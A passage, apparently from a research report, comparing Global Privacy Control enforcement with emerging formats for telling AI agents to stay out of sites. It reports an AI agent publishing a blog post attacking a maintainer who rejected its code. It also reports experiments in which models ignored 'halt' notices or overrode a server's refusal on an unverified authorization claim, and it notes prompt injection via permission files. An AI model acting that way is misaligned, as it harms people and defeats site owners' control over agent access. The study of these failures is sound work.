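Making compliance visible has taken longer. An early draft of the rules said businesses "should" tell visitors whether they had processed the signal. The version adopted in 2023 weakened this to "may", and the 2026 version changed it to "must". Charatan tested the effect of such notices on 775 people and found that without a sufficiently noticeable one, they were less aware of whether a site sold their data and less confident about it.

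On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal consultation on rules that would expressly recognize GPC and require businesses to honor it before loading any tracking technology used to sell or share data. The timing requirement matters because many sites set tracking cookies before asking for consent. Comments are due by 20 January 2027.

Other states have similar rules, but sources count them differently. *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* projected that ten states would require websites to honor GPC "or a similar universal opt-out mechanism" by the end of 2025. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm* lists only four that required GPC as of November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. The higher count may include states whose laws require some universal opt-out without naming GPC.

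### Who has paid for ignoring it

California's best-known case is still its 2022 settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora. Enforcement has become much more frequent since then. These are the main cases about opt-outs:

| Company | Date | Penalty | What California alleged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC and did not disclose that it sold data through cookies |
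| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Ignored GPC |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Shared visitors' data with advertisers without notice or a chance to opt out |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals; its "Decline All" button set off Meta's tracking code |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly hard |

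The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports the Sephora and Disney sums. CalPrivacy announced the FedEx decision in *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), and Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* describes the allegations. The joint Polaris investigation also produced Minnesota's first enforcement action under its consumer privacy law, according to De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026).

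Other fines under the CCPA include $1.35 million against the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025 and $1.10 million against the ticketing company PlayOn Sports in March 2026. The largest recent penalty, $12.75 million against General Motors in May 2026, concerned data from connected cars and had little to do with browser signals.

A fine of one or two million dollars is small for a company like Disney or Hertz, so the orders that come with the fines may matter more. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes an order requiring Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter, on different browsers and mobile platforms, and to review any new tracking technology before adding it. In a separate decision on the same day, the agency fined the clothing retailer Filson only $217,987 because Filson could not afford a fine in the millions. It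 also ordered Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied. For a retailer that relies on targeted ads, losing them for months could easily cost more than the fine.

From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers operating in the state to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal, so more people will be able to send one. As more people use it, obeying will cost websites more. When this happened with DNT, the advertisers withdrew their promise to honor it, but they cannot lawfully do that this time.

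### How many sites comply

A site that receives GPC has to tell its advertising partners that the visitor has opted out. It usually does this with a short code that researchers call a privacy string. In one widely used four-character version, "1YNN" means version 1 of the code, that the site has given the visitor notice, that she has not opted out, and that the site has not signed a particular industry agreement. If the site honors GPC, the third character should change to Y, making the code "1YYN". Researchers can therefore load a site from a California address with GPC off and then on, and compare the codes.

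In August 2022, Zimmeck and colleagues found that only 12% of the 464 sites they analyzed respected GPC. The attorney general had confirmed more than a year earlier that the signal was binding, so the legal duty alone had evidently achieved little. Charatan visited 25,000 popular sites every month from November 2022 to November 2023, as new privacy rules took effect, and found that the number respecting GPC increased. But the new rules exempted some smaller businesses, and 24% of the sites that had offered an opt-out link before the change stopped offering any way to opt out.

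Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They crawled 11,708 sites three times and looked at those that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of four kinds of privacy string or similar record. In December 2023, 44% of these sites (1,411 of 3,226) opted visitors out in every record they used, compared with 43% in February 2024 and 45% that April. Each time, 45% or 46% did not opt visitors out in any record, and the remaining tenth or so gave their partners contradictory information.

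The rise from 12% to about 45% is large, but it is not a precise measure of progress because the two studies chose their sites differently and used different methods. The 45% figure also covers only some of the sites that the law might apply to. Roughly two thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had no privacy string. Some of them may honor GPC in a way the crawler could not detect, and others may be too small for the law to cover.

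Some of the failures look more like carelessness than defiance. Sites that used OneTrust's consent software to record opt-outs did so 66% to 68% of the time. For a newer and more complicated industry code, the rate was 9% in the first crawl and 15% in the third. Forty-one sites owned by the newspaper chain Lee Enterprises did not opt visitors out in December, did so in February, and had stopped by April. Hausladen and colleagues recommend that regulators concentrate on big publishers, since one company's settings can apply to dozens or hundreds of sites.

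A correct privacy string doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Dawoud and colleagues cite a study by Aziz and colleagues in which 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out information that sites made available under an industry scheme.

### Do trackers stop?

Dawoud and colleagues looked at the cookies themselves. In mid-2025 they visited the home pages of 915 sites from California, using an ordinary browser and then several privacy settings. The CCPA covered 552 of the sites and not the other 363, so their data allow a direct comparison of DNT with GPC, and of sites that have a duty with sites that don't. This table shows how much each setting reduced cookies used for targeted advertising. The last two columns count only the cookies that outside companies were responsible for, mostly through code they had placed on the site:

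| Browser setting | All, covered sites | All, other sites | Outside companies', covered sites | Outside companies', other sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNT on | 34% | 44% | 8% | 23% |
| Cookies from other domains blocked | 28% | 41% | 1% | 20% |
| GPC on | 55% | 56% | 41% | 34% |

In the first two columns, GPC cut advertising cookies by about the same amount whether or not the law required the site to obey it, which suggests that the law makes no difference. Even DNT seemed to work fairly well, and Dawoud and colleagues conclude that websites still respect it.

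The second row makes this doubtful. Blocking cookies from other domains sends websites no request, yet advertising cookies fell almost as much as they did under DNT. On the covered sites, nearly all of that fall was in cookies that the sites set themselves, which the blocking should not have affected. Some other difference between the visits probably explains much of the apparent compliance with DNT and some of the response to GPC.

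Cookies from outside companies are more informative, because these companies are the likely buyers or recipients of the data. On covered sites, GPC cut these cookies by 41% and DNT cut them by 8%, a gap of 33 percentage points. On sites the law does not cover, the gap was 11 points. This difference is consistent with the legal duty having an effect, though the two groups of sites also differ in size and in how they make money. The privacy policies are also consistent with an effect, as 28.7% of the covered sites' policies include a promise to honor GPC, compared with 13.1% of the others. For DNT, the figure is about 2% in both groups.

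A promise to honor GPC is not very reliable, however. Of 110 covered sites that made the promise and set advertising cookies both with and without GPC, 39% did not reduce them at all. (This overstates the problem somewhat, because it leaves out any site whose advertising cookies disappeared completely when GPC was on.)

The privacy firm webXray got much worse results in March 2026 from scans of 7,587 websites popular in California, with and without GPC (MLex, *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds*, 2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the opt-out. CalMatters (2026) reports failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. In Google's case, webXray says a server received the opt-out and replied with an instruction to create an advertising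 cookie.

All three companies disputed the findings. Microsoft said some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes. Meta called the research a marketing ploy and argued that GPC restricts how companies share data, not whether they collect it. Google said it honors opt-outs "provided by advertisers and publishers".

Meta has a point about the law, since the CCPA regulates selling and sharing, and a cookie does not prove that either has happened. But Google's answer only works if websites pass the opt-out along, and Hausladen and colleagues found that many do not. The advertising firm can then blame the site, and the site can blame its software. CalPrivacy's acting head of enforcement, Lara Kehoe Hoffman, said when announcing the Hertz fine that companies cannot "shift responsibility to others". Yet in its main cases, California has penalized companies that run websites, not the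 advertising firms that receive the data.

Legal force has therefore raised compliance well above what DNT achieved, mainly in what sites promise and what they tell their partners. It has done less to stop data from reaching advertising companies. The effect of the 2025 and 2026 fines on compliance is unknown, because the only study that repeated the same test over several months and reported GPC-specific compliance rates ended in April 2024.

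### Three signals compared

| | robots.txt | DNT | GPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends it? | A site owner | A person, through a browser | A person, through a browser |
| Who must obey? | Nobody, under the protocol itself | Nobody | Businesses covered by the laws of California and several other states |
| What does obedience cost? | Little for search engines, more for AI companies | Revenue from targeted ads | Revenue from targeted ads and from selling data |
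| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Often, if the program uses its own name | Rarely, as nobody agreed on what a breach was | Partly: cookies and privacy strings are visible, but later use of the data is not |
| Who punishes a breach? | Nobody, though a site can block the program | Nobody | State regulators, with fines and orders |

Advertisers mostly ignored DNT because obeying it would have cost them a lot of money, whereas search engines could afford to obey robots.txt. GPC is also expensive to obey, but the threat of legal penalties has led a substantial share of companies to do so, though far from all.

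An AI agent that meets a refusal is in a position more like the advertiser's than the search engine's. A website that honors GPC loses some advertising revenue but keeps the visitor, whereas an agent that respects a refusal leaves its task unfinished, and its user may switch to an agent that ignores refusals. If providers expect this, voluntary compliance could be even harder to sustain than it was for DNT.

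A legal duty might change that, but it would be harder to enforce than GPC because the party that has to obey may be hard to identify. Under GPC, the person who sends the signal can remain anonymous. In another of California's examples, a man named Caleb visits a site without logging in, and the business has to honor his opt-out for that browser even though it doesn't know who he is. The business that has to obey is identifiable. Hertz, for example, runs its website under its own name, so a regulator that finds a violation there knows whom to fine. When a shop refuses an agent, the party that should obey may look like any other customer using Chrome.

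Auditors could get around part of this problem by running the test themselves, as they do with GPC when they visit a website with the signal switched on. They could build a website that refuses agents, give an agent a task there and watch what it does, much as Cloudflare did with Perplexity. Because they would have sent the agent themselves, they would not need to distinguish it from ordinary visitors. Such a test would show whether a provider's product generally obeys refusals. It would not help a shop identify a past visitor, and it would be little use against agents that people assemble from open-source software and run on their own machines.

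In another respect, agents might be easier to regulate than websites. Thousands of businesses have to configure GPC correctly, and many get it wrong. A handful of providers supply the most popular agents, so a change by one provider could alter the behavior of millions of users' agents at once. Hausladen and colleagues want regulators to start with big publishers for the same reason.

The GPC record also suggests where compliance with a site's refusal of AI agents would fail. An opt-out often gets lost between the website and its advertising partners, and a refusal could get lost in the same way if an agent hands part of its task to a cloud browser service or takes the page from a search engine's stored copy. Agent providers might also revive the advertisers' old objection to default signals if a hosting company turned on refusals for sites whose owners had never asked for them. A refusal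 would also need a clear meaning. California could enforce GPC partly because the law had already defined what people were opting out of, and no comparable definition exists for what an agent may do on someone else's site.

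## How can a third party tell an agent to stay out?

Suppose a shop wants AI agents to read its product pages but not to log in or buy anything. The owner could state that rule in one English sentence, but no widely used machine-readable format can express all of it. The closest match, a permission file called agent-permissions.json, is still a proposal. People without a website have even fewer options.

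### Robots.txt and Content Signals

The shop can start with robots.txt, leaving the product pages open and disallowing the pages for logging in and paying:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /products/
Disallow: /login/
Disallow: /checkout/
```

This comes close to the rule if customers log in and pay on separate pages, but in many shops they don't. A login box may open on top of a product page, and a "Buy now" button may place the order without loading another page. Robots.txt can't put a single button off limits. The shop could add stricter rules for agents it knows by name, such as ChatGPT-User, but these wouldn't cover agents that run in ordinary browsers.

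Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals to cover what happens to a page after a program has fetched it. The signals are an extra line in robots.txt with up to three settings: "search" for search results, "ai-input" for feeding the page to an AI model (to answer a question, for example), and "ai-train" for training. Each takes yes or no, and a missing setting expresses no preference. In July 2026, according to Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare began testing a fourth setting, "use", for how much a program may keep and republish. The shop might write:

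```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no, use=reference
Allow: /
```

Search engines may then list the products and AI assistants may draw on the pages, but nobody may train a model on them. The line has no setting for logging in or buying. The closest is "use=immediate", which Cloudflare defines as "Interact, but store and reuse nothing." That would restrict what an agent keeps but still let it press any button. A strict reader could take "ai-input=no" as a ban on agents even reading the products, because an agent has to feed a page into its model to read it.

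Many sites publish Content Signals, mainly because Cloudflare does it for them. When the scheme launched, Cloudflare was already managing robots.txt for more than 3.8 million domains, and it added "search=yes, ai-train=no" to all of them. The wiki sysdesign-wiki reports that Cloudflare measured 4% adoption as of April 2026. But Lumar's *Content Signals* reports that no crawler has committed to honoring the signals, and Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google's John Mueller has said Google does not yet respect them. Site owners therefore still need rules for individual bots. For instance, the software company Panic uses both Content Signals and bot-specific rules in its help site's robots.txt file.

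Cloudflare's defaults could also give AI companies a reason to ignore its signals. In 2025 it left "ai-input" out of the files it managed because it did not want to guess its customers' preferences. In July 2026 it added "use=reference", which permits excerpts and links but not summaries, to the files of every customer who had turned on the managed version. These customers had chosen to refuse training, but they may not have thought about summaries. An AI company could object, as advertisers did to Microsoft's Do Not Track default, that the setting does not reflect a choice the customer made.

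### The IETF's AI Preferences

An IETF working group called AI Preferences has been developing an official vocabulary since early 2025. It first planned to finish around August 2025. According to slides from a later IETF meeting, the group's last call, the final check for agreement on a document, had failed, and the group had asked to move the target to August 2026. By spring 2026, according to IETF minutes, it had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary.

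*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories left in its draft of 19 August 2026. "AI model training" means using something to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" means selecting items and linking people to their locations, without AI summaries. A site can allow or disallow each category, and if it does neither, its preference is "unknown". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. The shop would write "train-ai=n, search=y" to disallow training and allow search. The draft lets recipients decide whether to follow a preference, and it carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

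An agent shopping for shoes fits neither the training nor the search category, since it does not train a model or send its user to the shop. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide to the drafts, lists AI answers as a third use the group is trying to distinguish. Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reports that the definitions of training and search were mostly settled by November, but the argument over this broader category continued.

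On 30 October 2026, the largest companies moved ahead of the group. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal for training alone, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses the ordinary robots.txt format but puts a purpose where the name of a bot would go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
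Disallow: /
```

The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but all four companies have committed to support it by 2027, and Cooper points out that support from such large companies could make it the standard in practice. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that existing rules, even a ban on all bots, do not count as a preference under the scheme, so the shop would have to add these lines.

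The companies also plan to apply the signal differently. Google will treat it as an opt-out from Google-Extended unless the site sets that control separately. Google-Extended also covers the use of pages in Gemini's answers, so a shop that opted out of training could accidentally disappear from those answers. Microsoft has created a separate setting for answers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training", and OpenAI's existing crawler controls remain in place.

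Even perfect compliance with all of this would not keep agents out of the checkout, because Content Signals and AI Preferences govern how content is used. A training crawler that respects Kelley's signal still downloads the page, since the signal only restricts what the crawler does with it afterward. An agent could likewise honor every preference the shop has expressed and still log in and order the shoes.

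### A permission file for agents

Samuele Marro and colleagues designed agent-permissions.json for actions. As *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* describes it, a site puts the file at a standard address, "/.well-known/agent-permissions.json", where agents can look for it. A link in the code of a single page can replace the general file with special rules for that page. The central part of the shop's file could look like this:

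```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content",
    "selector": "*",
    "allowed": true },
  { "verb": "submit_form",
    "selector": "#login-form",
    "allowed": false },
  { "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": ".buy-button",
    "allowed": false }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Log in to a customer account or place an order." }
]
```

Each resource rule combines a verb for an action an agent might take with a selector, the notation web designers already use to pick out parts of a page for styling. Here "#login-form" selects the form with that label in the page's code, ".buy-button" selects every button of that type, and the asterisk selects everything. So an agent may read the whole page, but it may not submit the login form or click a buy button.

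The software that operates the agent's browser can enforce these rules without relying on the model's judgment. If the model tries to click "Buy now", the software checks the button against the file and blocks the click if a rule forbids it. This is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the model to follow the rules, but it only works if the agent's developer has built in the check. The check may also be harder for agents that work from screenshots, because they choose a point on the screen and the software has to work out which button is there.

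The action guideline at the end covers what the selectors miss. If a redesign renamed the buy button, for example, the rule about it would stop working without anyone noticing. The guideline would still apply because it describes the behavior in ordinary language, but it works only if the model reads, understands and follows it.

The two kinds of rule still don't cover every use of a customer's account. A local agent often works in a browser where the customer is already logged in, so it never submits the login form. It can open her order history or change her delivery address without breaking the login rule or, if read literally, the guideline. The shop would do better to forbid "using a customer's account" than "logging in".

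The format also allows compromises. A shop could permit purchases but add a "human_in_the_loop" condition, which requires the agent to get a person's confirmation, or it could limit how many times an hour an agent may click a button. A separate field can direct agents to a server built for software, where they could get prices and stock levels without reading the shop's pages.

The plain-language guidelines create a security problem. Attackers hide instructions in web pages to hijack agents, a technique called prompt injection, and a malicious site could put such instructions in its permission file. The paper therefore advises developers to treat the file as untrusted input. That is sensible, but training an agent to disregard instructions from websites may also teach it to disregard the shop's refusal. One possible solution is to let the file restrict what an agent does but not give it new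 tasks.

Marro and colleagues have built a Python library that lets agents read the file and a tool that generates one from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". Widespread use would depend on whether the companies that make popular agent software build in the checks by default. Marro and colleagues expect developers to want this because compliant agents should be blocked less often. But the shop would first have to recognize which agents comply, and the file doesn't help with that.

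### ai.txt, agents.txt and terms.txt

Three other proposals use text files in the style of robots.txt. The most detailed about content is ai.txt (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to control what AI systems do with individual parts of a page. A site could forbid an AI to summarize its paragraphs or crop its pictures, or it could permit an action and attach a written instruction, such as how to summarize. The format's 14 actions, including "Train", "Translate", "Cite" and "Manipulate", all apply to content. The shop could therefore stop agents from summarizing its product descriptions but not from buying the products. Song and colleagues intend the list to be extensible, so someone could add "Purchase" later.

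*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents.txt as part of a much larger redesign of the web. A site would grant different levels of access depending on what the agent intends to do, rather than simply allowing or refusing it. The agent would send its identity, the person it represents and its purpose with each request, so a site could in principle treat browsing and buying differently. But the proposal is based on the principle that an agent should inherit the access rights of the person it represents, with limits on speed instead of outright blocks. Since a customer may log in and buy, her agent could too, and the proposal is meant to replace refusals like the shop's rule.

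Chowdhury's terms.txt sets terms for each part of a site and each purpose. The shop could write:

```
Path: /products/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: agent allow use=reference
Path: /checkout/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: agent deny
```

"Unsigned" visitors send requests without a cryptographic signature. Human customers' browsers don't sign their requests, so the shop has to admit unsigned visitors to the checkout or lose its sales. The shop would refuse an agent there if it signed its requests and declared its purpose, but one that did neither could get through with the human customers. The design works better for paid articles, where a publisher can require every automated visitor to sign. Chowdhury has built a working prototype, but ai.txt, agents.txt and terms.txt are still proposals.

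### Notices at the moment of access

An agent that never looks for a permission file won't find one, so another approach is to deliver the refusal where the agent is already working. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a format called the Recuse Signal. It consists of one line that software can recognize, followed by an explanation in ordinary language. Adapted for the shop, it might read:

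```
RECUSE/0.1 deny; scope=all-automation; ref=https://shop.example/agents
AI agents may read our product pages but may not log in or buy.
If you are an AI agent, stop here and tell your user.
```

The word after the version number is the directive, and there are four:

- **deny** means that the agent must withdraw, and it should pass the notice on to whoever is in charge of it.
- **throttle** means that it may continue, but cautiously and at a limited rate.
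- **warn** is advice only.
- **halt** is for an agent that is already at work. It must stop even if its task is unfinished, apart from any small step needed to leave things in a safe state, and then report what it has done.

Munirathinam designed the signal mainly for company systems, where an agent may hold an employee's valid password and look just like that employee. On a server reached through SSH, a common tool for remote login, the signal appears in the banner before login. On a PostgreSQL database, it arrives as a routine notice. On Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, it appears as a warning when the agent tries to change something, so agents that only read data never trigger it. Munirathinam tested working versions for all three systems.

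An operator can send "deny" without detecting agents, because it can show the same banner to everyone. But before sending a "halt", somebody has to notice that an agent is doing something it shouldn't.

Under the specification, a website's server sends a halt in a header of its next response. An agent that works from screenshots or page text would not see the header unless its browser software passed it on. A pop-up on the login page would probably work better for the shop.

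A pop-up can also address the user instead of the agent: "This shop does not accept orders from AI agents. If an agent is shopping for you, please take over." A cautious agent might distrust a command from a website, but this notice gives information its user would plausibly want. The drawbacks are that every human customer sees the notice too, and that agents learn to close pop-ups because so many sites have cookie banners. If the notice is a picture, an agent that reads only the page's text will miss it.

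### People without a website

Among people without a server, volunteers who maintain open-source software are the best equipped to turn agents away, because most of their projects already publish rules in a guide for contributors. A maintainer can add that code from AI agents is unwelcome or that a human must take responsibility for every change. Many coding agents also look for a file called AGENTS.md, which normally contains instructions for building and testing the code. A refusal there is more likely to reach the agent than one in a guide written for humans.

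In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted human contributors, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post attacking him. It is unclear whether the agent had read the project's policy beforehand, but even with the policy in place, Shambaugh still had to deal with the submission.

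In video meetings, the host can usually make participants wait for admission and turn away a note-taking agent that joins under a recognizable name. The other participants can only object or leave. Some note-taking apps record the sound on their user's own computer, so they never appear in the list of participants. Meeting invitations have no widely used field for "no AI note-takers", so an agent designed to respect that request has no standard place to check for it.

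Email and telephone users have the fewest ways to tell an agent to stay out. A program can mark its emails as automatic with the standard "Auto-Submitted" label, but recipients have no standard label for refusing such emails in advance. A recipient can write "no messages from AI agents" on her profile or contact page, but an agent that got her address from a mailing list will not see it. Someone who answers the phone can state a preference only after the agent has called.

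### Too many formats and no reply

The shop now has eight formats to choose from:

| Format | Can it forbid logging in and buying? | Adoption in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt | Only if they have their own addresses | Very common on websites, with uneven compliance |
| Content Signals | No | Millions of domains, but no crawler has committed to it |
| AI Preferences | No | Unfinished; four large companies plan to support a related training signal |
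| agent-permissions.json | Yes, by button and in plain language | Proposal with tools for sites and agents |
| ai.txt | No | Proposal |
| agents.txt | Possibly, though its principles favor access | Proposal |
| terms.txt | By address, for agents that sign their requests | Proposal with a prototype |
| Recuse Signal | Yes, in plain language at the login or checkout | Proposal with versions for three systems, none of them websites |

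More formats are likely to follow. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that new AI standards groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly, though with less direct duplication than one might expect. The formats in the table cover somewhat different things, but a shop can't know which of them a given agent will check, so it would have to publish several and keep them consistent. An agent's developer can't know which formats shops will publish, and could reasonably put off supporting any of them until one is widely adopted.

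The formats also handle mistakes differently. If the shop mistypes a value in an AI preference, the preference becomes "unknown". If it mistypes the directive in a Recuse notice, the agent should treat the notice as a refusal. There is no common rule for which file the agent should follow if robots.txt allows a page but the permission file forbids every click on it. A reasonable start would be to follow the stricter one, as the AI Preferences draft does with conflicting statements.

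The most important thing missing is probably a shared vocabulary for actions. The IETF group took well over a year to define training, which is a fairly narrow activity. "Buying" has more borderline cases, such as putting the last pair of shoes in a basket, which some shops reserve for a few minutes, or booking a hotel room that the guest pays for on arrival. Cloudflare already has a category called "Transact" for bots that carry out checkouts, separate from "Agent". But it uses these categories to sort bots for its customers, and Content Signals has no matching setting that a shop could publish.

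Almost none of these formats confirms to the shop that an agent received its rules. The shop's server log may show that something downloaded the permission file, but not whether the rules reached the model, and a provider may be using a copy it saved earlier. Chowdhury's terms.txt provides the most evidence, because the server issues a signed receipt recording which terms applied to each request it served. The receipt proves what the shop delivered under those terms, but not what the agent did afterwards, and it doesn't cover agents that don't sign. In most cases, a shop that finds an agent's order in its system cannot tell whether the agent ignored the rule or never received it.

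## Do agents obey when they are told to stay out?

A shop can't tell from its own logs whether agents obey refusals, but a researcher who controls both the agent and the server that refuses it can. In the one direct test of this kind, four fairly old AI models obeyed most refusals they received before starting a task. Orders to stop halfway through worked less well, and two of the three models given them never stopped. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the shopping agents people use now, so third parties mostly have to go by what providers promise.

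### What providers promise

Most providers promise little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six came with an explicit statement that the provider's crawlers respect robots.txt. Sixteen had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots) or how the agent gets into websites. Twenty-one had no documented policy of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

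The six promises cover only crawlers, and a provider may use a different program to shop or log in. One company, Browser Use, even advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

The index records what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues did not test how any agent behaves, so some agents may obey refusals without any published policy, and others may break the policy they have. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The index also predates the personal agents of autumn 2026, such as Meta's Muse.

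The largest providers are more specific in their instructions for site owners. All five of those in the table below say that their main crawlers obey robots.txt or can be controlled with it. They differ on pages that a program fetches because a user has asked for something:

| Provider | Program | What it does for users | Does it follow robots.txt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Opens pages to answer questions | "May not apply" |
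| Google | Google-Agent | Browses and performs actions | Generally not |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opens links and helps AI complete tasks on websites | May bypass it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Opens pages to answer questions | Generally not |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Opens pages to answer questions | Yes |

OpenAI gives itself the most discretion, since it says robots.txt rules "may not apply" and a site owner cannot tell when they do. Google exempts every fetch that a user triggers, so it treats Google-Agent, which can act on a website, the same as a program that collects news feeds. Meta is the most open about agents, and gives helping AI to "complete tasks for users" as a reason its fetcher may bypass the file. The bot directory Can AI See It quotes Perplexity documentation that is almost identical to Google's. Perplexity promises that its crawler will not index the text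 of a page that robots.txt disallows, though it may still index the headline and a brief factual summary.

Anthropic promises that its three named bots will obey robots.txt and that it won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites it crawls. It warns site owners against blocking its IP addresses instead, because a bot that can't reach a site can't read its robots.txt. The promise doesn't cover Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when it completes tasks in a browser that Anthropic hosts. There it goes by the name Claude-Agent, which has a separate policy. One product that works this way is Claude Duet, a personal agent that CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes as a research preview for paying subscribers on a waitlist. A shop that disallows Claude-User, the program that reads its prices, therefore shouldn't assume it has also disallowed Claude-Agent,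 which might place an order.

### Is it the user's own visit?

The four providers that claim an exemption all justify it on the grounds that a person asked for the page. A browser also fetches pages on request, and nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt before it opens a link. So if a customer may open a shop's page herself, her assistant should also be allowed to open it and tell her the price. Staufer and colleagues quote Perplexity's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant".

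The argument that an agent may ignore a ban when a user sends it is fairly convincing if the request is for one page and the ban is general, since an owner who disallowed all bots in 2015 was not thinking about AI assistants. It is much less convincing if the owner has listed ChatGPT-User by name, because that owner has considered this kind of visit and refused it. Comparing the agent to a human assistant doesn't help the argument, because a shop that turns away professional shoppers can also turn away one sent by a customer.

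The argument also gets weaker as agents do more. A user who asks for "running shoes under $100" hasn't chosen any of the pages the agent opens and may never see them. If the agent then reserves the shop's last pair, that is quite different from a browser loading a page.

Anthropic's policy shows that a large provider can obey these bans and still sell an assistant, though Anthropic probably loses access to fewer pages than its rivals would. According to Search Engine Journal, 9% of the European sites in TollBit's data and 26% of the North American ones disallowed Claude-User in the first half of 2026. More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other AI page fetcher, so OpenAI would lose more pages by making the same promise.

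### Refusals before the task begins

All of these policies concern robots.txt, which a provider's software can check without involving the AI model. Munirathinam tested what the model does when it reads a refusal itself, using the Recuse Signal on a real server that Munirathinam controlled. The agent had a working login and the harmless job of reporting what percentage of the server's disk was full. When it connected, it received a "deny" notice telling AI agents to disconnect.

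In the main experiment, five models made 20 attempts each. An agent counted as obeying if it withdrew without trying to run a command. Four of the models obeyed in 66 of 80 attempts, or 82.5%. Their rates ranged from 55% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fifth, Meta's Llama 3.3, mostly produced garbled output and never connected. It registered the notice in only three attempts and obeyed in none of them, so Munirathinam left it out of the total. Without the notice, the agents completed the job in 98 of 100 attempts, so the notice clearly caused the withdrawals.

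Munirathinam also tried the milder "throttle" and "warn" notices. No agent that saw either one withdrew, in 176 attempts, so the models were responding to what the notice asked and not just to its presence. But agents did not slow down either, and none passed the warning on to its operator. The study gives no evidence that a shop willing to admit agents can get them to reduce the load on its server by asking.

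In an earlier, smaller experiment, Munirathinam gave some agents instructions that contradicted the notice. Their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task) said that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o withdrew in all five attempts without this claim, but went ahead in four out of five with it. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time, as did Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had only two attempts. In its explanation, Claude Code treated the server's own notice as more authoritative than a secondhand claim about what the owner wanted.

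GPT-4o's behavior would be correct if the claim were true, since an owner can make exceptions to her own rule, but the agent had no way to check. Whoever writes the system prompt can claim that a shop has approved the agent, and the shop will never see the claim. Munirathinam didn't test the more common case, where the user has authorized the agent and the site owner hasn't. A model that can't tell the user's permission from the owner's would ignore nearly every refusal, because nearly every agent has its user's permission.

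### Orders to stop halfway through

In the second part of the study, Munirathinam gave agents a longer job on the same server. They had to check its disk, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a "halt" notice with an instruction to stop at once.

Neither OpenAI model stopped in any of 40 attempts. After the notice, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. Half of the notices arrived at the end of a command's output, where a real server would have to put them, and the agents never mentioned those. The other half arrived as messages in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged every one, but only after finishing the work.

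Munirathinam then repeated the experiment with Gemini, placing the notice in the command output, and Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 attempts. The table combines these results with those from the main refusal experiment:

| Model | Withdrew when refused at the start | Stopped when told to halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
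| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |

Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well once an agent is already working on a task. That holds for the OpenAI models, but Gemini did slightly better halfway through than at the start (a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts). The table shows more clearly that obedience in one situation doesn't predict obedience in the other. GPT-4o-mini, for example, obeyed every time at the start but did very badly once it was partway through.

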